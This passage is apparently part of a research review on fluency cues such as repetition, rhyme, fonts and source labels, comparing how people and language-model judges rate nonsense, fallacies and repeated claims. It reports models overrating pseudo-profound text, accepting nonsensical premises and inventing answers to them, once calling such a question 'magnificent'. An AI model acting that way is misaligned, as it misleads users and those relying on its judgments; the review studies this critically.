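Rhyme has a similar effect. For *Birds of a Feather Flock Conjointly (?)* (2000), McGlone and Tofighbakhsh collected unfamiliar rhyming sayings and reworded them to remove the rhyme, changing "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" to "What sobriety conceals, alcohol unmasks", for example. People rated the rhyming versions as more accurate descriptions of human behavior. The advantage shrank when the experimenters told participants to separate what a saying claimed from how it sounded, so a simple instruction may reduce this bias.

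Needlessly long words make a text harder to read. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006), Oppenheimer replaced words in texts such as application essays with longer synonyms, and readers thought the authors less intelligent. A font that was hard to read had the same effect. But when the text was faint because the printer was obviously running out of toner, readers overcorrected and thought the authors more intelligent. This is good evidence that readers were judging by ease of reading, because people should stop relying on ease once they can see that its cause is irrelevant.

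Repetition is the most thoroughly studied cause of fluency. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before, which is called the illusory truth effect. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first reported it in *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity* (1977). They gave students lists of 60 plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. Twenty statements were on every list and the rest were new each time. The average truth rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7 on a 7-point scale, while ratings of new statements stayed about the same.

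The meta-analysis *The Truth About the Truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) covers 51 studies of the effect. Repeated statements scored about half a standard deviation higher than new ones, and about 0.4 standard deviations higher than their own first ratings. The size of the effect therefore depends slightly on the comparison used, which matters when matching a human figure with one from a model.

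Repetition can be evidence for a claim when it comes from several independent people. In these experiments, however, statements recurred only because the researchers had put them on the list again, so the repetition was not evidence that they were true.

*Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (Fazio, Brashier and colleagues, 2015) reports that repeating a false statement raised people's truth ratings of it even when it contradicted something they knew. One such statement gave "sari" as the name for the pleated skirts that Scots wear, and the researchers tested whether each participant knew the correct fact. They infer that people sometimes rely on fluency without consulting their knowledge. An AI judge that passes a test of factual knowledge may therefore still be susceptible to repetition.

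### How obscure text can seem deep

These experiments suggest that people rate a text more highly when it is easy to process. Yet pseudo-profound sentences, and perhaps Eriksson's equation, seem to get higher ratings because they are impossible to understand. Both findings can be right, partly because participants rated different qualities. Hasher and colleagues asked whether statements were true, Pennycook and colleagues asked how profound they were, and Eriksson asked about the quality of research. For example, "Newborn babies require constant attention" is plainly true, but few people find it profound.

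A text can also be easy to read but hard to interpret. "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" has four familiar words in a normal order, but it is hard to say what it claims. Sperber's guru effect depends on how hard a text is to interpret, whereas print contrast affects only how hard it is to read.

Tracy and colleagues varied how hard pseudo-profound text was to read without changing its meaning. In their first study, 135 people rated 60 sentences, half in the plain font Calibri and half in Vladimir Script, which imitates ornate handwriting. The ratings, which combined how profound, meaningful, understandable and believable each sentence seemed, averaged 4.84 for the plain font and 4.66 for the ornate one. Longer paragraphs of generated postmodern prose gave a similar result with 141 people (5.11 and 4.92), as did a repeat of the first study with 250 people (3.65 and 3.48). Ease of reading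 evidently makes nonsense seem more profound, as it also makes statements seem more true.

*Disfluent fonts don't help people solve math problems*, by Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, combined a famous experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found that hard-to-read fonts made no difference to how many problems people solved. The experiment tested the idea, suggested by researchers, that difficult print makes people think harder. Participants did spend longer on difficult print.

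A fourth study by Tracy and colleagues, which added inspirational quotations, also gives reason for doubt. The font did not reliably change the 185 students' ratings or the gap between quotations and nonsense. Students who spent longer on nonsense in the ornate font rated it lower, but this pattern did not hold for the quotations. However, students chose their own reading times, so the more skeptical ones may have taken longer. My best reading of such data would be a small general drop in ratings, with little evidence that students told quotations from nonsense any better.

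In the first study, participants who found the sentences profound also tended to call them understandable, with a correlation of 0.93. This also fits poorly with the idea that people mistake their own confusion for depth, which predicts high ratings for profundity and low ones for understanding. But the correlation compares people rather than sentences, so it may partly reflect some participants' habit of rating everything highly.

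These distinctions do not resolve a conflict in the evidence on long words. *From Complexity to Clarity* (Markowitz, 2024) compared scientists' summaries of their own papers with simpler ones written by GPT-4. The 274 participants rated the writers of the simpler summaries as more credible and trustworthy but less intelligent. In a second experiment, with 250 people and more summaries, the difference in perceived intelligence remained, but the differences in credibility and trustworthiness were no longer statistically significant.

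Oppenheimer's readers had also judged intelligence, but had favored the simpler writing. Readers may expect technical language from a scientist but not from a university applicant. The two sets of summaries also had different authors and may have differed in content, so word choice is not the only possible explanation. A researcher could settle the matter by writing each passage with either short or long words and with either a clear meaning or none, then asking separate groups to rate its truth, its depth and its author's intelligence.

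### The sizes of the effects

The table shows four effects for which it is possible to give a size in standard deviations.

| Cue | What people rated | Difference | Standard deviations | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist instead of guru | Credibility of nonsense | 0.70 on a 7-point scale | 0.41 | 10,195 people in 24 countries |
| Meaningless equation | Quality of research | 4.7 on a 100-point scale | 0.22 | 200 people, one experiment |
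| Plain instead of ornate font | Pseudo-profound text, mostly | 0.10 to 0.19 points | About 0.1 | 711 people, four experiments |
| Repetition | Truth of statements | 0.5 on a 7-point scale, in the 1977 study | 0.4 to 0.5 | 51 studies |

These effects are measured in different kinds of standard deviation. The 0.22 for the equation is the average advantage divided by how much that advantage varied between participants. Tracy and colleagues report effects of 0.27 to 0.44 for the font in their first three studies, but these figures mostly reflect how consistently the font changed ratings. The change is much smaller when divided by the ordinary spread of ratings, as in the table. Choosing the formula that reflects consistency could make the font's effect, or an AI judge's bias, look three times as large.

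The repetition effect has the strongest support, with dozens of studies, and it persists even when people already know the facts. The Einstein effect comes from a single project, but the sample was very large and the direction was the same in every country. The neuroscience effect has replicated at a smaller size, but the effect of brain images has failed to replicate. The evidence for print contrast and rhyme comes from small samples of students, and the evidence for Eriksson's equation effect comes from one modest online sample, so a human baseline for any of these three would need a new and larger experiment.

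## Language models given the pseudo-profound text test

A language model can take the receptivity scale in almost the same form as a person. Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues (2023) made the first direct comparison in *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness*.

### GPT-4 and five smaller models

The researchers tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and five much smaller ones: Flan-T5 XL, Vicuna, Tk-Instruct and two versions of Llama-2. Each model rated the 30 pseudo-profound sentences from Pennycook and colleagues' Study 2, along with ten motivational quotations and ten mundane statements from the same paper.

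A model might have read the 2015 paper during training and remembered which sentences were fake, so the researchers collected 30 new sentences from the same sources and made another 30 by replacing nouns in the originals with related words. (The reworded sentence they print as an example, "Forgiveness means letting go of the hope for a better past", makes good sense.) Ratings of the three sets did not differ, so memory probably had little effect, and the main analysis uses only the originals.

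Each experiment ran 20 times, with ten different prompts. One prompt repeated the instructions that the human participants had read, two added worked examples, and seven told the model to think step by step or to compare the sentence with others.

The pseudo-profound sentences received an average rating of 3.70, compared with 2.56 from people. Herrera-Berg and colleagues describe 3.70 as an average for the models in general, but they report statistics only for GPT-4 in the main text, so the figure is probably GPT-4's. It is close to "definitely profound" (4) and higher than the average rating any of the six human samples in the earlier table gave to real quotations. If people's ratings follow a bell curve with the spread found in Study 2, about 7 people in 100 would also give the pseudo-profound sentences an average of 3.70 or more.

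The models and the people did not do exactly the same task. The human figure of 2.56 includes ratings of ten of Chopra's tweets, and without them it would be 2.46. The people who rated the mundane statements were in Study 3, where pseudo-profound sentences averaged 2.72. The models gave one rating per reply, so they presumably saw each sentence alone, while people saw a whole list. Still, the choice of human sample changes the baseline by only about a quarter of a point, far too little to explain a difference of 1.14.

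### Leniency and discrimination in the six models

The models' ratings of quotations and mundane statements help to separate response bias from poor discrimination.

| Model | Ratings compared with people's |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Higher for all three kinds of sentence, by similar amounts |
| Llama-2, both versions | Higher, especially for pseudo-profound sentences |
| Flan-T5 XL, Vicuna | Higher only for pseudo-profound sentences |
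| Tk-Instruct | Lower, including for motivational quotations |

GPT-4's pattern of ratings points to response bias. If it adds about 1.1 points to its ratings of every kind of sentence, it separates quotations from nonsense about as well as people do, and subtracting 1.1 would correct the bias. The evidence for a uniform increase is a statistical test that found no reliable difference between the three kinds of sentence, but the test used only 50 sentences and could have missed a modest difference.

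Such a subtraction would not correct Flan-T5 XL or Vicuna. They overrated the nonsense but not the quotations, and this narrower gap suggests that they distinguish the two less well than people do. Both versions of Llama-2 seem to combine the two problems, although a model that already rates quotations very highly has little room to rate them higher. Tk-Instruct underrated the quotations as well as the nonsense, so its low ratings of the nonsense don't by themselves show that it was suitably skeptical.

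The models' ratings of individual sentences agreed weakly but reliably with people's. After controlling for sentence type and prompt, people rated a sentence 0.15 points higher, on average, for each extra point a model gave it.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback may explain part of the models' leniency. In this training, people compare a model's answers, and the model is adjusted to make the preferred kind more likely. Of the two versions of Llama-2, the one Meta had trained this way gave consistently higher ratings. Herrera-Berg and colleagues suggest that such training may make models too credulous, which is plausible because people may prefer a model that responds warmly to whatever they show it. But the evidence is a single pair of models, and the version without this training already rated the sentences higher than people did, so human feedback cannot be the whole cause.

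### Worked examples and step-by-step prompts

Two of the ten prompts lowered GPT-4's ratings of pseudo-profound sentences to the human level. These prompts contained one or three examples, such as "Imagination is inextricably connected to the flow of external reality", and explained that the examples were pseudo-profound bullshit because the combination of words had no meaning. GPT-4's ratings of quotations and mundane statements did not reliably change. The gap between its ratings of quotations and nonsense must therefore have widened by roughly a point, so the examples helped GPT-4 tell the two apart instead of just lowering its ratings overall.

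Unlike the human participants, GPT-4 saw three labeled fakes first, and people shown the same examples would probably have given lower ratings too. GPT-4 may also have learned from the examples to give lower ratings to sentences containing words like "karmic" and "external reality", regardless of their meaning. The quotations use plain language, so this shortcut would not change their ratings. The smaller models responded less to the examples and still failed to detect the nonsense.

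The seven prompts that asked for steps or comparisons did not help. Herrera-Berg and colleagues call this surprising and suggest that detecting the nonsense requires knowledge of the world. A simpler explanation is that the models had no opportunity to reason. Chain-of-thought prompting works because the model writes out intermediate steps and then uses them as input for its answer. In this experiment, the models produced only one token (a word or part of a word), which the researchers read as the rating, so a model told to "think step by step" had to give its rating before it could write any steps.

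Six of the seven prompts also gave little guidance on rating nonsense. They told the model to choose a low number if the sentence resembled a mundane statement and a high number if it resembled a motivational one, and pseudo-profound text resembles motivational statements. One prompt mistakenly called its motivational example "mundane." The null result is therefore very weak evidence about whether reasoning helps a model recognize pseudo-profound text.

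### Two readings of the human average

Pennycook and colleagues found an average of 2.6 in Study 1 and concluded that participants "largely failed to detect that the statements are bullshit". Herrera-Berg and colleagues took an average of 2.56 from Study 2 as a sign that people had succeeded. They counted any rating below 3, the middle of the scale, as "not profound", and GPT-4 failed by this rule.

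The scale's labels support the 2015 interpretation. Only a 1 means "not at all profound", so a person who averages 2.56 saw at least some depth in most of the sentences. But "failed to detect" is also too strong, because the instructions did not ask participants to look for nonsense.

GPT-4 gave higher ratings than people whichever interpretation is right, but the interpretations differ on whether matching people is a good result. When examples brought GPT-4's ratings down to the human level, it had either learned to recognize nonsense or come to share a human failing. A new model that averaged 2.9 would detect the nonsense by the 2023 rule, but by the 2015 interpretation it would do worse than people who had already failed.

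People also disagree about which texts are bullshit. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports two studies, with 1,200 and 300 participants, that checked an AI judge's labels for several kinds of bullshit. Agreement between participants ranged from 0.03 to 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI judge matched the majority's label 70% to 90% of the time, and always did when at least 80% of participants agreed. A human majority may therefore be a useful standard for texts that most people agree on, but it is a poor one for texts that divide them.

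### What a classifier can find inside Llama-3

GPT-4's high ratings might mean that it cannot represent the difference between deep and empty sentences, or that it represents the difference but does not use it when rating them. Thomas (2026) points out in *Mapping ‘Profundity’ in LLMs* that ratings alone cannot show which explanation is correct, and therefore examines the internal representations of Llama-3 8B, a small model from Meta.

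The test used 600 statements: 200 quotations from authors such as Sophocles and Tolstoy, 200 pseudo-profound sentences from a generator that Thomas built, and 200 mundane statements written with the help of Claude. Llama-3 turns each statement into a list of 4,096 numbers. Thomas trained a linear classifier, which multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results, to sort the statements into the three groups. It correctly classified 98.33% of statements that were not in its training data, and all of its mistakes were on quotations.

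Thomas then compressed the 4,096 numbers to three, keeping the distances between statements as accurate as possible. The main dimension correlated (0.66) with concreteness, which is how far words refer to things people can see or touch. Mundane statements were mostly separate, while the quotations and the pseudo-profound sentences, which are about equally abstract, partly overlapped. Thomas suggests that models may base profundity ratings on abstraction, vocabulary and style. This would explain why empty abstract sentences get high ratings, but the study didn't test it, because it never asked a model to rate profundity.

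The classifier's task was probably too easy to show that Llama-3 represents meaninglessness. The generator filled 130 templates to make 200 sentences, so many sentences must have shared a template, and the classifier could learn to recognize the templates. The quotations also used more common words, averaging 5.95 on a logarithmic scale of word frequency, compared with 5.26 for the pseudo-profound sentences. Assuming normal distributions with the spread Thomas reports, a cut-off on word frequency alone would correctly sort about 82% of these two groups. Many of the quotations may also have been in Llama-3's training data.

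Thomas acknowledges that style may have contributed to the separation and proposes making all three kinds of statement from controlled templates. It would also be useful to train the classifier on one generator's sentences and test it on another's. If accuracy remained high, the first generator's templates could not be the reason for the separation.

Thomas also compared this base model with a version that Meta had trained for conversation. He asked the chat version to rate how similar pairs of statements were, and the three groups overlapped more in the resulting map. Thomas concludes that training on human preferences does not improve discrimination and may weaken it. This agrees with the Llama-2 result, but Thomas used internal numbers for the base model and written ratings for the chat model. The extra overlap could easily come from the 0-to-100 ratings, which lose information that the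 internal numbers contain.

### Newer models and other kinds of nonsense

All six models in the 2023 study are obsolete. Nobody seems to have published a test comparing a model from 2025 or 2026 with people on the 2015 sentences, so it is unknown whether the 1.14-point difference has shrunk, vanished or reversed.

The closest recent work is by Christoph Heilig of Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), Heilig started with a plain passage about a man walking in the rain and added increasingly far-fetched imagery and jargon. OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 rated the literary quality of each version out of 10 and consistently preferred the nonsense, including lines such as "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". They did so even with reasoning turned on, which is better evidence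 about reasoning than the one-token answers of 2023.

A high mark for literary quality is not clearly a mistake, since a poem can be good without making a statement. Heilig's other finding, that nonsense in an argument could raise or lower a model's assessment of it, is more relevant to AI judges. Heilig apparently had no human comparison group. Henry Shevlin, a researcher at the University of Cambridge who was not involved, doubted that people are very different from the models. Heilig also noticed that GPT began calling some of the published test phrases a "literary experiment", which suggests that OpenAI had adjusted the model to recognize them, so later tests need new sentences.

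Leniency also appears in more ordinary judging tasks. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), three AI judges rated research ideas that scientists had also rated. The judges' scores clustered in the upper middle of the scale, and no judge's scores had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' on any criterion. A judge that gives nearly everything a fairly good mark will also give one to empty text, so a high rating for nonsense may reflect general leniency rather than a response to how profound the text sounds.

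But models don't give high ratings to every kind of odd sentence. *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts* (Olsen and Padó, 2026) compared how sixteen crowd workers and two small models, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, rated how much sense 200 strange sentences made, on a scale from 1 to 7. Both models gave lower ratings than people, whose average was about 3.9. Llama's most common rating was 1 and Phi's was 2.

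This is the reverse of the 2023 result, perhaps because the sentences were odd without sounding deep ("The thunderstorm runs the portrait") and raters judged how much sense they made instead of how profound they were. People also had an advantage because they alternated between rating a sentence alone and rating it after reading a short context that a model had written for it, which may have encouraged them to imagine contexts for the other sentences. With a context, the average human rating rose to about 5.3. Both annotators gave the thunderstorm sentence a 1 at first, but its rating rose to almost fully sensible with a context in which lightning made the figures in a portrait appear to run.

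Models can also be too skeptical. *Drivel-ology* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 1,200 sentences in six languages that look like nonsense but have an implied meaning, such as a joke or a moral point. Models often mistook them for shallow nonsense. Training a judge to give low ratings to anything strange would therefore improve its receptivity score while making it worse at recognizing unusual but meaningful text.

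### Questions that make no sense

Several recent benchmarks test whether models object to a nonsensical question or answer it. The best known is Peter Gostev's BullshitBench, whose second version contains 100 questions in software, finance, law, medicine and physics. The questions use real terminology in ways that make no sense. One concerns the "fiduciary intensity" of paragraphs in a board resolution, a quantity that does not exist in law. Three AI judges decide whether each answer clearly rejects the premise, partly challenges it, or accepts it.

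Arena, a website that ranks AI models, reports clear rejection rates from 2% to 91% across 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, GPT-5.4 scored 48% and the older GPT-4o-mini scored 2%. The results depend heavily on how partial challenges are counted. In May 2026, Gostev's project page, petergpt's *BullshitBench v2*, added a chat version of GPT-5.5, which clearly rejected 34 questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27. It therefore identified a problem in 73 cases, more than twice the number it clearly rejected.

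An AI judge needs to notice nonsense but does not have to refuse a user's request. Ashita Orbis' critique *BullshitBench v2* argues that the benchmark mixes noticing with refusing. A search for telling phrases found that about 6% of the answers marked as accepting nonsense explicitly flagged it. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, wrote that "Fiduciary Intensity" was not a standard legal term, then defined it and built a scoring system around it. The judges gave this answer no credit, which seems fair if the benchmark measures whether users end up misled, but the model had noticed that the term was not standard.

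Reasoning did not reliably help on this benchmark either. Orbis tested 25 models with different amounts of reasoning. More reasoning improved the scores of 8, worsened those of 11 and made no significant difference to 6. Orbis attributes much of the harm to the scoring rules, since reasoning made many models write longer answers in which any objection was less prominent, but this explains only part of the problem. When asked one nonsensical legal question, Gemini 3 Pro without extra reasoning said that the effect it was asked about was zero. With reasoning, it called the question "magnificent" and constructed an answer. A user would have learned more from the first reply, although Orbis sees deeper understanding in the second.

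Other benchmarks suggest that the difficulty is not specific to Gostev's scoring. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) report in *AbstentionBench* that reasoning models fail on unanswerable questions. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks about concepts that do not exist, so any information in the answer must be invented. Larger models and reasoning models often answered these questions at higher rates than smaller general-purpose models. Arena, however, found that larger models tended to reject more nonsense, so the effect of size probably depends on the kind of question.

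BullshitBench has no sensible questions for comparison. A model that objected to every question, sensible or not, would score 100%, so the results cannot distinguish an ability to spot nonsense from a general tendency to object. The benchmark also does not report results for people. A lawyer might immediately recognize "fiduciary intensity" as meaningless, or might assume it was a term from another specialty and try to answer helpfully. Without a human group, a score of 48% could be well above or well below what a qualified person would achieve.

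## Source labels, repetition and style: models compared with people

Unlike BullshitBench, two studies from 2026 tested people as well as language models. Both varied a label saying whether a human or an AI wrote a text. According to one study, the labels mislead mainly people, but according to the other, they sway both people and models.

### Fallacies under different labels

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) used short comments on news articles. Half of the comments contained a common fallacy, such as a slippery slope or the claim that something is right because it is traditional. Each of 505 Americans read 32 comments and rated how logically accurate each one was, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely).

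The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups. One group learned nothing about the source. Each of the others read that all the comments were written by a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance, or an AI with human assistance. In fact, people with AI assistance had written all of them. Three models, since superseded, rated the same comments with the same labels.

| Judge | Fallacious, no label | Fallacious, "human" | Fallacious, "AI" | Sound, no label | Sound, "human" | Sound, "AI" |
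|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.40 | 3.35 | 2.53 | 3.87 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.72 | 2.83 | 2.58 | 3.52 | 3.50 | 3.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.33 | 2.41 | 2.29 | 3.67 | 3.67 | 3.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.20 | 2.22 | 2.18 | 2.94 | 3.00 | 2.67 |

The human label raised people's ratings of fallacious comments by 0.95 points. "Human with AI assistance" had almost the same effect (a rating of 3.37), while "AI with human assistance" had little (2.59). The human label raised the models' ratings of such comments by only 0.11 for GPT-5.2, 0.08 for Gemini and 0.02 for Claude.

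The human result is surprisingly large, about twice the Einstein effect relative to the length of the scale, even though "written by a human" is a much weaker recommendation than "written by a physicist". It is also odd that people did not rate the sound comments higher when they were labelled as human-written. If people simply trusted human writers more, they should have, and the average rating of 3.87 left room for an increase.

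Nahar and colleagues suggest that people who saw a reassuring label read less carefully, which would explain why they missed fallacies but still accepted sound arguments. The two groups with mainly human authorship finished sooner, in about 25 minutes instead of 28, but three minutes is a small difference over 32 comments. A label effect this large from a single online study also needs replication.

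### Ignoring the label and spotting the fallacy

A judge that ignores labels may still be poor at judging arguments. To measure how well a judge separates sound arguments from fallacious ones, Nahar and colleagues subtract the average rating of fallacious comments from the average rating of sound comments. This difference has the same strengths and weaknesses as the bullshit sensitivity score.

The gap is 3.87 − 2.40 = 1.47 for people who saw no label and 0.42 for people who saw the human label. The models' gaps are harder to state because the paper gives two sets of averages. The averages in the table above come from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between comments. An appendix gives plain averages for the same prompt, and these are further apart.

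| Judge | Adjusted gap, no label | Adjusted gap, "human" | Plain gap, no label | Plain gap, "human" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.47 | 0.42 | not given | not given |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1.35 | 1.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.34 | 1.26 | 1.90 | 1.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 1.29 | 1.33 |

The plain gap is about 0.55 wider for every model, with or without the label, and the paper does not explain why. This does not affect comparisons between models or between labels, but it does affect the comparison with people.

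The plain averages are probably fairer than the adjusted ones, because only they fit the direct comparison, in which Gemini rated sound comments very slightly higher than people did. Across the five labels, people's ratings averaged 3.84, while Gemini's plain average was 3.86 and its adjusted average was 3.59.

On the plain averages, Gemini separated sound from fallacious comments better than people who saw no label did, while GPT-5.2 and Claude did slightly worse. On the adjusted averages, all three models did worse than these people, and for GPT-5.2 and Claude the gap between sound and fallacious comments was only about half the human one. By either measure, GPT-5.2 and Claude barely reacted to the human label but were worse at telling good arguments from bad than people who saw no label.

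All three models had a wider gap than people who saw the human label. An organization that hides authors' identities from its human reviewers would therefore hold an AI judge to a stricter standard than one that shows them.

Prompts that told the models to look for fallacies step by step did not help them tell fallacious comments from sound ones. Without a label, GPT-5.2's plain gap shrank from 1.35 to 1.25, Claude's from 1.29 to 1.11 and Gemini's from 1.90 to 1.64. The gaps shrank because the models lowered their ratings of sound comments even more than their ratings of fallacious ones.

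### Trust in health answers

In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied trust instead of logic. Forty people, almost all from non-medical fields, each read 12 answers to health questions, some written by health professionals and others by GPT-4o. Either kind could carry a human or an AI label. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 5 on statements such as "I trust this information", and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score.

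On average, people trusted answers more when they were labeled as human (3.80) than when they were labeled as AI (3.67). The true source had a larger effect in the opposite direction, with GPT-4o's answers averaging 3.85 and the professionals' 3.62.

Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were also in the fallacy study, rated the same material. All eight gave higher trust scores under the human label, and most of the differences were statistically significant. Sun and colleagues plot the models' scores but don't tabulate them, so it is hard to tell whether the models shifted by more or less than the 0.13 shift in people.

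When a follow-up test replaced the label with the meaningless placeholder "[TAG]", the models' scores were closer to those for the human label than to those for the AI label. This suggests that the AI label lowers trust more than the human label raises it.

The researchers also recorded where people looked and measured attention in six open models. Attention is the weight a model gives each earlier token when it produces the next one. People looked at the label more often when the label said "human" and at the answer more often when the label said "AI". The models gave more attention per token to the label than to the answer, and more to the human label than to the AI label.

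The similarity does little to explain why trust changed, because the attention a label receives appears to be a poor guide to its effect on the verdict. The placeholder often drew the most attention, although it had no meaning and did not produce the highest trust.

### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the texts in each study. Sun and colleagues used answers from professionals and a capable model, without planting errors. The closest match in the fallacy study is its sound comments, which people rated almost equally under the human and AI labels (3.77 and 3.81). So a label could have a small effect on people's trust in decent health answers and a large effect on their acceptance of bad arguments.

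The models' results are also closer than the two papers' conclusions imply. In the fallacy study, GPT-5.2 rated sound comments 0.27 higher under the human label than under the AI label, Gemini rated them 0.21 higher, and Claude 0.33 higher. All three differences are larger than the 0.13 that the health study found in people.

The labels had a statistically significant overall effect on the models, but no two labels differed reliably after a correction for multiple comparisons. Nahar and colleagues call the models "comparatively stable" because of the second result, though with only 48 sound comments, the tests could easily have missed a shift of this size. To show that a shift is too small to matter, researchers need a test that compares it with a limit set in advance.

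The shifts also go in the same direction in both studies, which suggests that models mark down text labeled as AI-written. In the fallacy study, the models' ratings were about the same with no label and with the human label, and lower with the AI label. The pattern was the same with the placeholder in the other study. By contrast, the AI label hardly affected people in the fallacy study, while the human label made them lenient towards fallacies.

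Together, the results suggest that labels affect models at least as much as people when the text is sound, but affect people much more than models when it is flawed. The finding for sound text is tentative because it rests on shifts that were not individually significant and on a comparison between different tasks.

The wording of the labels may also have contributed. "All comments are written by a human" doesn't indicate expertise. The health study's design description gives the labels as "Human Authored" and "AI-Generated", but its technical appendix gives the human label as "Human Professionals". If participants saw "Human Professionals", the label was also an authority cue.

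The two studies also differ in whether a shift is an error. A reader can find a fallacy in the comment itself, so the label should make no difference, and the 0.95-point shift is clearly a mistake. Someone without medical training often cannot check a health answer and may reasonably rely on who wrote it. People's preference for GPT-4o's answers suggests that the label was a poor guide here, but participants had no way of knowing that. A model that could answer the medical question itself has less reason to rely on the label.

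If an AI overseer reviews only the work of other AI systems, marking all of it down equally for AI authorship would act like a stricter threshold and would not change how the work is ranked. GPT-5.2 came close to this, marking down sound comments by 0.27 and fallacious ones by 0.25. Claude marked down sound comments by 0.33 and fallacious ones by 0.04, so the AI label made it worse at separating the two, although this difference too could be due to chance.

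### Repetition in GPT-3

*Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of repetition on 1,000 people in the UK and on a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. Both rated statements drawn from a set of 100, such as "Death Metal is very popular in Finland". Each participant rated 32 statements for truth, interest, importance or sentiment, then rated a second set of 32, half of them repeated from the first.

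The study also had 1,000 simulated participants, but each was the same GPT-3 model given a different selection of statements. The results are therefore precise for that model but can't be used to tell how models differ. GPT-3 had no memory between requests, so the second request began by repeating its earlier ratings and the full text of each statement.

The researchers described the effect of repetition with a straight line:

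rating when repeated = r + offset + tilt × (r − 3.5)

Here r is a statement's average rating when new, and 3.5 is the middle of the 6-point scale. The offset is the rise in rating for a statement with r = 3.5. A negative tilt means implausible statements gain more than plausible ones.

For truth ratings, people had an offset of 0.26 and a tilt of −0.15, while GPT-3 had an offset of 0.54 and a tilt of −0.18. A statement rated 2 when new would therefore rise to about 2.5 among people and 2.8 in GPT-3. One rated 5 when new would barely change among people and rise to about 5.3 in GPT-3. GPT-3's offset was about twice as large, but its confidence interval (0.22 to 0.95) overlaps with people's (0.12 to 0.39), so GPT-3 may not have been more susceptible.

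In both people and GPT-3, repetition did not raise ratings of interest, importance or sentiment. It also did not raise truth ratings if the participant had rated the same statement for truth the first time. In people, this suggests that considering whether a claim is true when they first see it offers some protection against the effect of repetition. GPT-3, however, could have copied its earlier truth rating from the recap.

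Despite this similar susceptibility, GPT-3 and people judged some statements very differently. GPT-3 gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" the highest possible truth rating, 6.0, while people gave it 2.0. A model can therefore match people's average response to a cue while making errors that few people would make.

### Four patterns in four small models

In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) repeated the test with the same 100 statements and four small models, but no human group. Each model played a social media user and read five feeds of four posts each. One statement appeared in every feed. The model then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher or lower repeated statements scored than new ones.

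| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues attribute Gemma's pattern to the illusory truth effect because its truth ratings rose more than any others. They attribute Qwen's pattern to mere exposure, a general liking for familiar things, because its importance ratings rose even more than its truth ratings. Llama showed a small truth effect, but its other ratings fell. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not reliably change.

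The researchers suggest that Gemma is the best stand-in for people in simulations of misinformation, but none of the four models reproduces the human pattern well. Besides raising Gemma's truth ratings, repetition made it rate statements as more important and more cheerful, which did not happen with the people in the 2023 study. Llama was the only model in which repetition raised truth ratings alone, as it did in people, and the effect was small.

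The study collected 336,000 ratings, but many of them add little evidence. Each test ran three times with nearly identical results, and changing the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, made almost no difference. The other posts in the feed accounted for 25% of the variation in ratings, compared with 6% for repetition, type of rating and choice of model combined. A single measurement of a model's susceptibility to repetition may therefore depend heavily on the surrounding text.

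Gemma and Qwen shifted about twice as much as the students in the 1977 experiment, whose truth ratings of repeated statements rose by half a point on a scale of the same length. This is only weak evidence that the models are more susceptible than people, because the procedures differed. The students saw each repeated statement three times over four weeks, while the models had five copies in the prompt when they gave their ratings. The models had also chosen whether to share or comment on each post, and a model that had just shared a claim might rate it as true to be consistent rather than because the claim was familiar.

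### What fluency could mean in a model

Psychologists explain the illusory truth effect by fluency, but it is unclear what fluency would be in a language model. A standard model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token whether the text is simple or difficult, so fluency cannot mean that a text takes less effort to process. A model that receives text as a list of tokens also has no equivalent of print contrast.

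One candidate is predictability. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, so researchers can measure how well it predicted a text of n tokens:

average log-probability = (1/n) × the sum of log p(token | all earlier tokens)

A common way to report this is perplexity, the exponential of the negative average log-probability. If a model typically gives the correct next token of an unfamiliar sentence a probability of 0.05, the perplexity is 20. If the sentence has already appeared in the prompt, the model can largely copy it, so the typical probability might rise to 0.8 and the perplexity would fall to 1.25. Common phrasing and polished prose also tend to be predictable, so perplexity could cover several things that make a text fluent for people.

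A statement's high probability would explain a bias only if the model also treated predictability as a sign of truth. Griffin and colleagues consider it possible that a model's internal activity differs between familiar and new statements, and that this difference affects whether the model calls a statement true.

They also describe explanations that do not involve fluency. The training text may contain many cases of people accepting claims they have often heard, and the model may imitate those people. Or "true" may partly mean something like "often said" in ordinary use, and the model may have learned this use. The model may even have picked up a pattern that was never in its training text.

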